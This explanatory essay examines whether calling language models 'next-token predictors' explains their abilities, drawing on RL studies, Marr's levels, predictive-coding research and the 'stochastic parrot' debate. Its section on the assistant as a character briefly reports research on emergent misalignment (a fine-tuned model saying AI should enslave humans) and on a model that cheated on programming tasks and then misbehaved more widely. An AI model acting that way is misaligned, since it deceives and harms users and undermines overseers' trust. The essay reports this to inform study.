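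The changes from reinforcement learning can be concentrated in a few tokens. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model with reinforcement learning, which raised its accuracy on 120 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then generated solutions with the base model, but substituted the trained model's most likely token wherever it differed from the base model's. This replaced about 4% of tokens and raised accuracy to 18.4%. Making the base model start with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, and changing nothing else raised accuracy to 13.2%.

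Each borrowed token affects everything the base model writes afterwards, so even a small share of them can change its reasoning substantially. The solutions with borrowed tokens were nearly twice as long as the base model's own. Zhang and colleagues also tried a sampling method that favours whole responses the base model already finds likely. It brought no consistent gain on AIME, so reinforcement learning had done more than make likely responses likelier; the rewards had added information about which answers were good.

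### Does reinforcement learning create new abilities?

Yue and colleagues tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each of ten problems, while the trained model has a 90% chance on six of them and no chance on the other four. With one attempt per problem, the trained model solves 54% of the problems on average and the base model 5%. With 100 attempts per problem, the base model will probably solve all ten, and the trained model only six.

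They found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems that include images. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percentage points more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. The researchers read the base model's solutions to 25 school-level problems that it rarely got right, and for 24 of them, at least one solution used correct reasoning.

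Distillation, in which a model trains on solutions written by a stronger one, increased the number of problems the model could solve when given many attempts. Developers usually distil with next-token loss, so in this comparison the model gained new abilities by learning to predict another model's text. Reinforcement learning mostly made existing abilities more reliable.

*Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in 14 pairs of base and post-trained models on tasks that require tools. The 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 models attempted each task in a simulated online shop 128 times. Post-training raised the share of tasks that the model completed every time from 0 to 26%, but also raised the share it never completed from 12% to 44%. With the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 4, the base model still completed fewer tasks at least once in 128 attempts than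 the post-trained version did.

This test does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the post-trained models had gone through their developers' whole training process. The researchers also turned off extended reasoning, which may have hidden some of what the models had learned. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) cites other work in which training on tool use did enable models to do things their base versions could not.

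The sampling step helps explain why new abilities are hard to get through reinforcement learning. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that if every response in a GRPO group fails, each reward equals the group average and the model learns nothing from the problem. With a success rate of 1 in 10,000 and groups of eight, all eight responses fail more than 99.9% of the time.

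Cai and colleagues gave models a few solutions written by a teacher model, for problems at or just beyond the limit of what the models could solve in 256 attempts, and then used reinforcement learning. After three rounds, pass@256 (the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts) was on average 9.8 percentage points higher than for the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning had lowered it by 0.5 points. Training can therefore extend the range of problems a model can solve, although part of the gain here came from the teacher's solutions.

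Models can also learn to combine skills they already have. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, describes an experiment by Yuan and colleagues in which models first learned functions such as f and g individually, without seeing f(g(x)). Reinforcement learning then taught them to compute f(g(x)), and the skill carried over to new settings. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. After reinforcement learning, models could solve problems with more numbers than they had trained on and produce solutions with unfamiliar structures.

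Qu argues that the effect of reinforcement learning depends on the model it starts from. In Qu's experiments with small models, some could reliably carry out every step of a task but failed to improve, because they never happened to produce a complete solution during training. A modest number of worked examples of the combined task made large gains possible.

Whether training adds a new ability depends on what counts as new. Byrnes considers a problem that takes 20 correct steps in a row, where a base model gets each step right 10% of the time. Its chance of solving the problem is 10⁻²⁰, so in practice it never succeeds. If training raises the figure to 95% per step, the model succeeds 36% of the time. Byrnes would not call this a new way of solving the problem, since the base model could already take every step. But for anyone using the model the ability is new, because no practical number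 of attempts would have got a solution from the base model.

Most of these experiments used open models with 35 billion parameters or fewer, and much less reinforcement learning than leading companies now use. We can't infer from them how much reinforcement learning contributed to the models that solved open mathematical problems in 2026.

### The assistant as a character

Piper's critic also suggested that hidden instructions make a chatbot's predictions sound like a character speaking, until a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around its training) "destroys the illusion". The pseudonymous writer Janus similarly argued in *Simulators*, a 2022 essay on LessWrong, that a base model resembles a simulator that only continues text but can run many characters with their own goals and opinions. On this view, post-training makes one character, the helpful assistant, much more likely to appear.

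Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) developed a related view in *Role play with large language models*. In one of their examples, a chatbot says it has thought of an object for a game of twenty questions. The chatbot need not have settled on one, and if the user regenerates its final answer, it may name a different object that also fits everything said so far. A person who did this would be cheating, but it makes sense for a system that continues the lines of a character playing the game. In his later note, Shanahan says that thinking of chatbots as role-playing makes it safer to describe them in human terms.

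Describing the model as a predictor is meant to explain why fine-tuning it on one behavior can change others. Text by one person tends to be consistent, so a good predictor should infer what kind of person is writing and continue the text accordingly. If fine-tuning teaches a model to do something that only a certain kind of person would do, the model may pick up that kind of person's other traits.

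Betley and colleagues (2025) found an effect like this in *Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples in which an assistant gave users insecure code without warning them. The model then gave disturbing answers to unrelated questions, saying for instance that AI should enslave humans. The effect disappeared when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The code was equally insecure, but writing it no longer suggested a malicious author. The result surprised many researchers, so the character view explained it mostly after the fact.

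OpenAI researchers later found more direct evidence inside a model. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identified a feature associated with morally dubious characters. Strengthening this feature produced the bad behaviour, and weakening it reduced the behaviour.

Anthropic set out its version in 2026 as the persona selection model, in which pretraining teaches a model many characters and post-training selects and refines one of them. Anthropic uses this to explain its own finding that a model trained to cheat on programming tasks started to misbehave more widely, but not when the training prompts included instructions to cheat. On this account, cheating when asked to is compatible with being a decent character. Anthropic leaves open how completely the assistant character accounts for a model's behaviour.

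Byrnes expects the character view to explain less as companies do more reinforcement learning. He argues that imitating people produces human kinds of behaviour, good and bad. His example is Sydney, Microsoft's 2023 Bing chatbot, which he says had no reinforcement learning and was erratic in a very human way. He argues that reinforcement learning favours whatever raises the score, whether or not any person would act like that. He doesn't claim to know how quickly this second kind of behaviour replaces the first.

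### Tools and agent software

Most people use a language model as part of a larger program. Shanahan starts with the bare model and describes a series of systems built on it. A chatbot adds the sampling loop and a second loop that alternates between the user and the model. Developers can then add images, web access, the ability to run code, or a robot body. "Next-token predictor" describes the model inside all of these systems, but with each addition it leaves out more of what the system does.

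Piper, for example, used Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code to modify a video game. When the game crashed, she mentioned a screenshot on her desktop. The agent found the file, read the error message and fixed the problem. The model produced its commands one token at a time, but the error message came from the game.

The surrounding software can also change how well the same model performs. Oh and colleagues gave eight base models a simple system prompt and a program that accepted tool requests in looser formats, without changing the models' weights. On one benchmark, their average success rate rose from 5.6% to 15.6% with one attempt, and from 15% to 49% with 32 attempts.

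## At what level of explanation does the description belong?

"Next-token predictor" describes the problem developers give a network during pretraining. It doesn't describe how, or whether, the network solves it. The neuroscientist David Marr drew a similar distinction in his 1982 book *Vision*, and cognitive scientists now apply it to language models.

### Marr's cash register

One of Marr's examples was a cash register. What he called the computational level explains which problem the machine solves, in this case addition. Shoppers expect the same total whatever order the cashier rings up the items in, which addition guarantees. The algorithmic level covers how the machine represents prices and what steps it takes. One register may add decimal digits from the right and carry, while another converts the prices to binary first. The implementation level covers the parts that carry out the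 steps, such as gears or transistors. Someone who knows only that the register adds can predict the total for any basket, but can't tell which algorithm or parts it uses.

In *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) put next-token prediction at the computational level. They start there because developers wrote down the training objective, so researchers understand it, while much about the trained network is obscure. Similarly, biologists can apply aerodynamics to every bird, but some species flap and others soar, and their muscles, bones and feathers need a separate investigation. Ku and colleagues recommend studying a language model's algorithms with methods from cognitive psychology, such as analysing errors, and its implementation with methods like those of neuroscience, such as changing part of a network's activity and observing the effect.

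When researchers asked GPT-3 how similar two musical notes were, its ratings fell as the notes got further apart but rose again for notes an octave apart, as people's ratings do. A helix with one turn per octave fits this pattern well, and nothing in the phrase "next-token predictor" suggests a helix. The ratings are only indirect evidence about the inside of the network, though, since a model might also produce them from what people have written about octaves.

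### The problem set and the problem solved

A cash register's intended purpose is a reliable guide to what it does, because buyers would return one that didn't add. Training doesn't guarantee that a network will do what was intended. Bachmann and Nagarajan's networks were meant to find paths through graphs but learned a shortcut, so "finds the path" is the wrong computational description of them. "Follows the next link" predicts what they did on new graphs much better.

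Ku and colleagues argue that the ideal solution is useful even when a system departs from it, because each departure gives researchers something to explain at another level. For instance, the probability that something happens and the probability that it doesn't must add up to one. A model that gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.7 and no rain 0.4 is off by 0.1. GPT-4's judgments broke rules like this systematically, in a pattern resembling the one psychologists find in people.

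After post-training, it is harder to tell whether a model is doing one task badly or another task well. Suppose a chatbot continues a rude internet comment more politely than the commenter did. It has predicted the text wrongly, but its response may be exactly what later training rewarded. Ku and colleagues call next-token prediction the "primary" objective of language models. That is fair for pretraining, but a researcher who measured a chatbot only against an ideal predictor would count some of its successes as errors.

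Researchers can also state the problem more or less narrowly. When Claude decides where to break a line, the useful statement is "does the next word fit in the space left?", because a researcher can infer from it which quantities to look for. "Predict the next token" is just as true, but it applies equally to rhymes and sums, so it doesn't narrow the search. The phrase belongs at the computational level, but most explanations of particular behaviour need a more specific problem at the same level.

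Some cognitive scientists would split Marr's algorithmic level in two, separating the algorithm from the architecture that runs it. In a neural network, the algorithm and its implementation are also hard to separate, because the weights serve as both. More seriously, some researchers who model the mind with neural networks suspect that many aspects of human behaviour have no functional explanation, a doubt Ku and colleagues also mention. If the same is true of language models, some of what they do won't be explained by any problem they solve, including predicting text.

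### Play-Doh and WD-40

Grzankowski and colleagues think chatbots are more than next-token predictors even when one asks only what they are for. They argue that a thing's function can change when people optimize it for a new use.

Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner but is now a toy. After children started playing with it, the manufacturer sold it as a toy and adapted it by adding colours and making moulds. WD-40's makers designed it to displace water from machine parts (hence the "WD"), but many people use it as a lubricant. Grzankowski and colleagues found little evidence that the company has changed the basic product to lubricate better, so on their view it is still just a water displacer.

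One way to decide how far to reduce a language model is to look at what it was optimized to do. If optimizing a model to predict tokens makes it more than a number cruncher, then optimizing it again to answer questions and give advice makes it more than a next-token predictor. Play-Doh changed function in a similar way, since it was first sold as a wallpaper cleaner and later as a toy.

This is a good reply to someone who says that a chatbot is "really" only for predicting text, but it has less to do with abilities than it may seem. Grzankowski and colleagues accept that WD-40 lubricates well even though lubricating isn't its function. Likewise, the original GPT-3 could add two-digit numbers, though nobody had optimized it for sums, and was still just a next-token predictor by their test. The test also depends entirely on a model's training history. If one model were pretrained on transcripts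 of questions and answers, and another with identical weights were trained with human feedback to answer questions, they would have different functions but give exactly the same replies.

Grzankowski and colleagues say the debate matters because it is hard to see how something that just predicts tokens could threaten humanity or deserve blame for biased output. But their own account of function gives a reason to reject the inference that a token predictor can't be dangerous. A thing's function doesn't limit its effects, so spilled WD-40 makes a floor slippery whatever its makers designed it to do.

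### Tokens, genes and lost explanations

Their other argument compares the token-level view with the gene's-eye view in biology, which George Williams proposed and Richard Dawkins popularized. On that view, natural selection acts only on genes. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that some explanations need larger units. "Selfish" stretches of DNA spread by making extra copies of themselves, even when this disrupts the rest of the genome. To understand the conflict between a selfish stretch and the rest of the genome, a biologist has to consider selection on the whole genome as well as on the stretch. An organism's development depends on its surroundings and on how its cells are arranged, as well as on its genes.

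One account of language models uses a distinction from the philosopher of biology David Hull. Replicators, such as genes, are what organisms copy and pass on. Interactors, such as organisms, interact with their environment as wholes, and their success determines which replicators spread. On this account, tokens are like genes, and sentences and paragraphs are like organisms. Someone who considers only tokens can therefore explain how a model assembles an answer, but not why the answer makes sense as a whole.

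The biology is more disputed than this suggests. Defenders of the gene's-eye view usually cite selfish DNA as evidence for it, since such DNA spreads at the organism's expense. Dawkins also included organisms in his account, as "vehicles" distinct from the replicators they carry.

The analogy also fits some kinds of training better than others. Grzankowski and colleagues describe a learner that picks a response at random and gives more weight to responses that succeed, much as successful types become more common in a population. Pretraining doesn't work this way, since the network never picks a token and then receives a reward for it. Reinforcement learning fits much better, because a whole response often succeeds or fails as a unit, as an organism does. An explanation that mentioned only tokens would leave out that this training selected for successful responses.

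Grzankowski and colleagues conclude that language models are next-token predictors and also "token network mapping devices", meaning that a model learns a web of associations among tokens, which captures grammar and possibly meaning, and that attention lets it use this web across long passages. But they say that both models in their baseball and baking example do this, so the label can't explain why one contains information about pitchers and the other about whisking eggs. A table of five-word sequences also records associations among tokens, so the label doesn't distinguish a transformer from simple counting. Researchers have also found a network that represents the colours of the discs on an Othello board, which are not associations among tokens. The label is more a placeholder for the results of mechanistic interpretability, which they also cite, than an explanation.

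### Scott Alexander's levels of optimization

In his Astral Codex Ten essay, Alexander argues that people who say "just a next-token predictor" confuse the process that shaped a system with how the system works. His levels are stages in how a system came about, unlike Marr's, which are three ways of describing one system.

Evolution shaped the human genome. The genome can't specify everything a person needs to know, such as their mother's face or the words of their native language, so it builds a brain that learns from experience. Alexander thinks the brain learns mainly by predicting what the senses will deliver next. This gives people knowledge they can think with, such as that tigers pounce. For AI, the companies take the place of evolution, and next-token prediction takes the place of learning from the senses.

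What shapes a system need not appear in its thinking. A monk can swear celibacy with a brain that evolution shaped for reproduction. A child may learn addition partly because it predicts what the teacher will say after "three plus three is", but a child who has learned it simply adds. Alexander says a language model working on a sum also simply adds, even if it learned addition because that helped it predict text. He expects both brains and networks to encode information in strange ways below the level of thoughts. He compares the curves that Claude uses to count characters with the doughnut-shaped patterns of activity that neuroscientists have found in brain cells that track location.

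Alexander concedes that the comparison with evolution is "slightly off" because it pairs the outermost process in humans with an inner process in AI. The outermost process in AI is a company pursuing profit, and the proper human counterpart of next-token prediction is the way brains learn. The more exact version of his argument therefore depends on a claim about neuroscience. He suggests the evolution version mainly because it is easier to teach.

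Another weakness of the parallel is that people can do arithmetic without reproducing, but a language model outputs next-token probabilities every time it runs. A base model was trained to predict the next token and still does so when it is used, so calling it a predictor is not in itself a confusion.

### Do brains learn by predicting?

Alexander says that neuroscientists increasingly see predictive coding as a key organizing principle of the brain. In this theory, the brain constantly predicts its sensory input, compares the prediction with what arrives and uses the error to improve its model of the world. The theory began as an account of certain responses in the visual system, and its supporters have since extended it to learning, movement and psychiatric disorders. *Ontology-constrained multi-LLM scoring of hypothesis support in the predictive processing literature* (2026) separates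 three claims: that the brain suppresses or sharpens its response to expected input, that error signals travel up through the layers of processing, and that the whole cortex works this way. Evidence for one doesn't necessarily support the others. Alexander's argument requires a further claim, that prediction is the main way brains learn.

Language models seemed to offer new evidence that the brain predicts upcoming words. In *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022) used electrodes to record brain activity as nine people with epilepsy listened to a 30-minute podcast. They represented each word as a list of numbers and fitted a linear formula to predict the brain signal from those numbers. The formula did better than chance even on signals recorded up to 800 milliseconds before the word began. They concluded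 that the brain, like GPT-2, continuously predicts the next word, though they added that the two process words through different internal mechanisms.

Goldstein and colleagues also asked 50 other people to guess every word of the podcast from the ten words before it. They were right 28% of the time on average, and the words they found easy were mostly easy for GPT-2 too, with a correlation of 0.79. This shows that people can predict words when asked, but not that they do it all the time or that they learned language that way.

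Other researchers compared whole models with the brain and found that models that predict words better also tend to match brain activity better. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports that the strongest transformers account for nearly all of the variation in brain recordings that a model could be expected to explain. *Evidence of a predictive coding hierarchy in the human brain* (Caucheteux, Gramfort and King, 2023) used scans of 304 people listening to stories and found that the match improved when predictions about words further ahead were added.

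### Useful features instead of prediction

Antonello and Huth (2024), in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, explain the match differently. Predicting words is one of many ways to discover useful features of language, they argue, and a brain that uses the same features may have acquired them in some other way. They took 97 representations of words from language models, translation systems and programs that label grammar, and measured how well each one predicted scans of five people listening to stories. They then correlated this with three other scores:

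| What the representation is good at | Correlation with its match to the brain |
|---|---|
| Predicting the next word | 0.847 |
| Predicting the other representations in general | 0.864 |
| Predicting features of an English-to-German translation model | 0.780 |

A representation probably scores well on all these measures because it contains many kinds of information about language. The first correlation doesn't show that the brain's goal is to predict words. By the same reasoning, the last correlation would show that the brain's goal is to translate English into German, even though none of the listeners spoke fluent German.

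They also compared the layers within GPT-2. The last layers are the best at predicting the next word, but the match with the brain peaked 60 to 80% of the way through the layers and then fell steeply. In the small version of GPT-2, the twelfth and last layer explained nothing in the scans that the ninth did not. Later work found a similar pattern. According to *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), models trained on 100 million words already match the brain about as well as models trained on billions, and further improvement in predicting words doesn't improve the match.

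The result about layers is a problem for anyone who thinks brain activity mostly represents the next word. Alexander can accept it more easily, because he claims only that prediction shapes the brain, and a system that learned by predicting may represent many other things, as GPT-2 does. Antonello and Huth consider this reply and object that a theory in which prediction is only an objective is too vague to test. They have a point about brains, whose objective scientists have to infer, but the pretraining objective of a language model is known because developers chose it.

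The signals before a word begins may also have a simpler explanation. Someone listening to a Sherlock Holmes story often hears "Sherlock" just before "Holmes", so the numbers that represent "Holmes" can help to predict the brain's response to "Sherlock", even if the listener isn't expecting anything. Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding*, tested this by running the analysis on the sound of the speech, which can't anticipate words. In natural speech, the numbers for a word predicted the sound before it, and predicted it better when the word was easy to guess, just as with brain activity. The effect remained after the researchers removed from each word's numbers everything that the previous word's numbers could predict.

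Schönmann and colleagues accept that people predict language, citing many studies in which brain responses and reading times depend on how predictable a word is. Antonello (2026), in *Does the brain really know what word is coming next?*, concludes that such studies are correlational and need causal experiments alongside them.

Outside language, the evidence for predictive coding is also mixed. *Auditory cortex neurons that encode negative prediction errors respond to omissions* reports that some neurons respond when an expected sound does not occur, which is hard to explain unless the brain has some kind of expectation. But the 2026 review *Hierarchical interactions between sensory cortices defy predictive coding* argues that the theory does not fit how sensory areas interact during perception and shifts of attention.

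### Prediction without training to predict

Even clear signs of prediction wouldn't show that a brain learned by predicting. Gupta and Tabas (2026), in *Prediction emerges in RNNs trained for perception*, trained recurrent networks to recover the current notes from noisy versions of Bach's music, but never to predict the next ones. The researchers froze the weights and fitted a simple linear formula to predict the next notes from each network's internal state. At moderate noise levels, the formula predicted them better than a model that received the current notes without noise but had no memory of earlier ones.

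The networks' activity also changed more when the next notes were surprising, which neuroscientists often take as a sign of predictive coding. With very little noise, the formula did no better than the model without memory, presumably because the networks could just pass on their input. A brain could therefore come to predict because prediction helps it interpret unclear sights and sounds. A researcher who examined only the trained networks could easily have guessed the wrong objective.

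Even if brains learn by predicting, they do so under different conditions from language models. *Predictive Minds* (Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov, 2023) compares language models with systems that reduce their prediction errors both by learning and by changing the world. A person's actions affect what they perceive, as when they wave a hand and see it move. In pretraining, a language model receives text that keeps switching between speakers, places and years, and its outputs don't affect what it receives next. Kulveit and colleagues described this gap as a matter of degree and expected developers to narrow it. Reinforcement learning with tools does so to some extent, because the model's commands affect what it reads next.

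### What survives without the brain comparison

If the comparison with brains fails, Alexander can no longer say that people are predictors on the same level as AI, or cite human thought as an example of what learning by prediction can produce. But his objection to confusing levels doesn't depend on that example. The argument he opposes depends on the assumption that a system shaped for one thing can do only that thing, and human evolution is enough to refute it. The networks that track an Othello board or count characters are even better evidence, because next-token training produced them and no analogy is needed.

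A defender of the description can accept all this and reply that the process that shaped a system still leaves traces in its behavior. People's taste for sugar makes more sense given that their ancestors often struggled to find enough calories. GPT-4's tendency to replace unlikely right answers with likelier wrong ones is a similar trace, and McCoy and colleagues predicted it from the training problem without looking inside the model. Such a prediction can apply to networks of quite different designs, whereas a description of one network's circuits might not apply to another network.

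The defender can also cite Marr, who thought the computational level was essential. He compared studying perception only through neurons to studying bird flight only through feathers. Placing "next-token predictor" at that level therefore doesn't diminish the description. But it doesn't justify saying "just a next-token predictor" either, because quite different algorithms can solve the same problem, and some of them involve keeping track of a game board.

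## Does "it only predicts the next token" refute claims about understanding, reasoning or belief?

The fact that a language model predicts the next token does not by itself refute the claim that it understands, reasons or believes. The argument also needs the premise that nothing that predicts tokens can do these things, and people who use the argument seldom defend that premise. Some prominent sceptics don't need it, because they have other reasons for doubt, such as a model's lack of intentions or of contact with the world.

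### The missing premise

In a column for the Western Standard, Lisikh, who works in IT management, writes that chatbots "don't think" and calls them "supercharged autocomplete engines". With the missing step added, the argument is:

1. A language model predicts the next token.
2. Nothing that predicts the next token can think.
3. So a language model can't think.

The second premise is false as it stands. The 60 people who guessed tokens on Shlegeris and colleagues' website were predicting the next token, and they could think. A sceptic may reply that a model, unlike a person, only predicts. That is true on the interface reading, which leaves open how the model arrives at its probabilities. The process reading would exclude a good deal of thinking, but it is false of the networks that track an Othello board or count the characters in a line.

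The argument also proves too much, since it would equally show that a calculator with a next-token wrapper can't add.

In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) compare the redescription fallacy to saying that a piano can't produce harmony because it is a collection of hammers striking strings. Similarly, a brain is a collection of firing neurons, but few people conclude that brains can't think. Millière and Buckner add that such an argument can be valid, but only with evidence that a system fitting the description inherently can't have the ability in question.

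We can sometimes show that a mechanism rules out an ability. A word-pair table can't tell "The keys to the cabinet" from "The key to the cabinet", because it uses only the last word. Theorists have proved that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in TC⁰. Both results concern a precisely defined ability and a mechanism described in far more detail than "predicts the next token". Nobody has a comparable proof about understanding, and it would be hard to write one while people disagree about what understanding is.

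### What Bender and her co-authors meant by "stochastic parrot"

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) starts from how people communicate. A speaker intends to convey something, both sides know they share some background, and each keeps track of what the other thinks. Readers do this even with authors they have never met, by forming a partial picture of who wrote the text. The paper argues that readers can't help doing the same with generated text, and so find a message in it that nobody put there.

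"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" says that no communicative intent, model of the world or model of the reader's state of mind lies behind a language model's text, because the training data "never included sharing thoughts with a listener" and the machine has no ability to share thoughts. It therefore describes a language model as a stochastic (partly random) parrot, a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to how they tend to combine, "without any reference to meaning". The paper distinguishes transformers from n-gram models, which usually covered five words or fewer, although its definition sounds like a description of an n-gram model.

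The fact that a language model is trained only on text doesn't show that it lacks a model of the world. The Othello network was trained only on lists of moves, yet it developed a representation of the board and used it to predict legal moves. We need experiments to find out how much of the world beyond a game board language models represent.

In *🎯🦜*, Salvaggio (2026) goes through the passage sentence by sentence and largely defends it, but finds its denial about the reader's state of mind the hardest part to accept. Developers use RLHF to fit a model's text to an imagined reader. This rewards text that people like, so a model could benefit from representing what they want. Only examining the model can show whether it has such a representation.

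The claim that language models lack communicative intent is the hardest to refute. Salvaggio points out that much of the web consists of people sharing thoughts with listeners, so the training data contains the words of this communication, but not the intent behind them. As Salvaggio puts it, "a dog can go to church, but it cannot be Catholic". A critic can accept that researchers have found a planned rhyme inside Claude and still ask whether Claude means to tell anyone anything.

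Salvaggio also argues that giving a model access to a railway timetable changes little about meaning, because the model still receives the train's position as text. But a passenger who reads the same timetable also learns about the train from text. If the passenger understands it and the model doesn't, the passenger must have something else that explains the difference, such as experience of trains.

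### A parrot need not be a predictor

"Next-token predictor" describes a model's inputs and outputs, or how developers trained it. Salvaggio takes "stochastic parrot" to mean roughly a system that produces fluent text without informed intention and operates without accountability. A system can fit one description and not the other. A text-diffusion model isn't a next-token predictor, because it fills in many words at once, but if Bender, Gebru and colleagues are right about intention, it is as much a stochastic parrot as ChatGPT. Someone who guesses the next word in an experiment is predicting text but isn't a stochastic parrot.

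The charge depends partly on accountability. A footnote in the 2021 paper discusses larger systems that steer a language model towards a certain style or topic, and says that such steering is not communicative intent. It suggests that one way to distinguish the two is to ask whether the system, or the organization that deploys it, is accountable for the truth of what the system produces. A new law could change the answer without any change to the model's weights, so although this part of the charge may well be justified, no experiment on the inside of a network could confirm or refute it.

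*In defense of stochastic parrots*, an essay from February 2026, gives a different reason for the label. It says that language models parrot their text because there is no conscious creature inside the servers. But a chess program isn't conscious either, and it can find moves that nobody has played before. A lack of consciousness would show that a model doesn't experience what it writes, but it wouldn't show that the model merely copies. The essay grants that millions of people find the models useful, so it doesn't use "parrot" to mean that the models are incapable.

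### Mitchell's distinction between models and systems

Margaret Mitchell, one of the paper's four authors, returned to the phrase in a 2026 post called *No, AI is not a stochastic parrot*. She applies it to language models but not to the larger AI systems that developers build from them. She says "parroting" is central to how a model learns, since training rewards it for correctly predicting each next piece of text. When people use the model, it produces short, probable continuations, but she says this doesn't mean repeating the training text word for word.

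This distinction removes some of the disagreement. On Mitchell's account, an agent that runs a program and reads the result isn't a stochastic parrot, even if it contains one. The remaining claim is close to the training reading and has the same limits. We can't tell whether a network represents a game board or plans a rhyme just from knowing that it learned by predicting text.

Mitchell also warns that people who see something human-like in a system's output tend to make assumptions about the mechanism behind it. The warning applies equally to people who hear a mechanical description of the training and assume the mechanism must be simple.

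Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, object even to saying that a chatbot answers questions or makes mistakes. They think such language can hide important limitations of "probabilistic automation systems", which they consider fundamentally different from human cognition. Their objection is sensible for words like "friend", which suggest affection and loyalty, but less convincing for "mistake". If a chatbot gives 72 as the sum of 37 and 45, it has made a mistake in the same sense as a faulty calculator. The word "probabilistic" doesn't settle much either, because developers can remove the randomness by always choosing the most likely token, without changing the network.

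Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the term "AI" lumps together separate technologies, such as protein-structure programs, chess engines and language models. Anyone who says that "AI" does or doesn't understand should therefore say which system they mean.

### What Shanahan meant by "does not really know anything"

Shanahan once wrote that a bare language model "does not really know anything" because it basically just predicts sequences. In his later note, he says that he was writing about the use of words and didn't intend a reductionist claim, though the sentence on its own looks like the argument with the missing premise. Following the later work of the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, he distrusts claims about what things really are. When he says that models don't literally have beliefs, he means that "belief" isn't always an appropriate word for what lies behind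 a model's statement, even if it would be appropriate for a person who said the same thing.

Shanahan thinks the word "belief" applies first of all to creatures that act, find things out and adjust what they do and say. Someone who doesn't know whether a pot across the room is full of water can walk over and look, but a chatbot that only exchanges text can't. He is still happy to say loosely that ChatGPT thinks someone wrote a certain paper, because this helps people make sense of the conversation. He also accepts talk of the knowledge encoded in a bare model. He thinks "belief" needs fewer caveats as developers add images, tools and eventually a robot body.

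So Shanahan doesn't rely on the missing premise that predicting tokens rules out belief. If it did, adding a camera and arms wouldn't help, because a model inside a robot still predicts tokens. He cares about whether the whole system can find things out and respond to them. Many systems of 2026 can do this to some extent. For example, the programming agent that Piper used opened a screenshot, read the error message and changed the program accordingly.

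His standard applies better to beliefs about pots than to reasoning. A mathematician can follow a proof from the text alone, so the pot example gives no reason to doubt that a text-only system could do so.

### Four arguments from a model's causal history

Other critics argue that a model's causal history undermines the evidence for a mind. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, divide these arguments according to whether they appeal to the model's training or to how it produces its output. They also separate the claim that a mental explanation is unnecessary from the claim that it is impossible. Their four examples run roughly as follows:

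| Appeals to | A mental explanation is unnecessary | A mental explanation is impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The model learned from people's descriptions of experience, so its own reports don't require consciousness | Understanding comes only from communicating with other speakers, and the model learned by predicting words |
| How the model works | The model's assertions are successful token predictions, so they don't require beliefs | Pain requires a body, and the model only multiplies matrices |

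An argument that a mental explanation is unnecessary must show that a rival explanation is incompatible with the mental one and better than it.

"It predicts the next token" often fails the first condition. Most people accept both that neurons cause a person's arm to move and that the person reached for a cup because they wanted coffee. A critic who says that token prediction rules out belief must either say that neurons rule out human belief too or explain why the cases differ. Some philosophers do deny that humans have beliefs in the ordinary sense, but their conclusion applies to everyone and doesn't depend on language models predicting tokens.

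Explanations from training have the same problem. Grzankowski and colleagues give the example of a text that says all men are mortal and Socrates is a man, then stops at "therefore Socrates is". Predicting the next word is also a small logic problem. So "it learned to predict text" and "it learned to reason" can both be true, since predicting some text calls for reasoning. The example shows only that the two explanations are compatible, because a model could complete such a famous sentence from memory.

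### The Sally-Anne test

Even if the explanations compete, the refutation works only if the one without mental abilities is better. It is simpler, but simplicity should decide only when the explanations are otherwise equally good. Grzankowski and colleagues argue that "it predicts tokens" is usually much less informative than an explanation that cites mental abilities. Their example is the Sally-Anne test, which psychologists use to study how children understand other people's beliefs. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. A child who says that Sally will look in the basket has recognized that Sally's belief is false.

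If a model also answers "the basket", it may have a general ability to work out what people believe, or it may have matched the story to similar ones in its training text. An altered story can help tell these apart. Suppose Sally watches through a window as Anne moves the marble, so the right answer is "the box". Suppose also that a model with the general ability gets such stories right 90% of the time, and a shallow matcher 30% of the time. Someone who starts with even odds and sees one right answer should give the general ability a probability of 0.45/(0.45 + 0.15), or 75%. Learning that the model predicts tokens would leave the odds even, because it does so under both hypotheses.

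A critic could reply that the training explanation does predict that small changes to the story will cause failures. Grzankowski and colleagues answer that this prediction comes from the hypothesis of shallow matching, which the fact of training doesn't imply. Their answer is right about the Sally-Anne test, but they go too far in suggesting that explanations from training account for everything in retrospect and predict nothing. McCoy and colleagues used the training task and facts about web text to predict that GPT-4 would do worse when the right answer was unlikely. By the same reasoning, a model should lean towards "the basket" even in the altered story. But a model that leans towards the usual answer can still have some ability to track beliefs, just as GPT-4 could partly decode a cipher and still write "own" for "owl".

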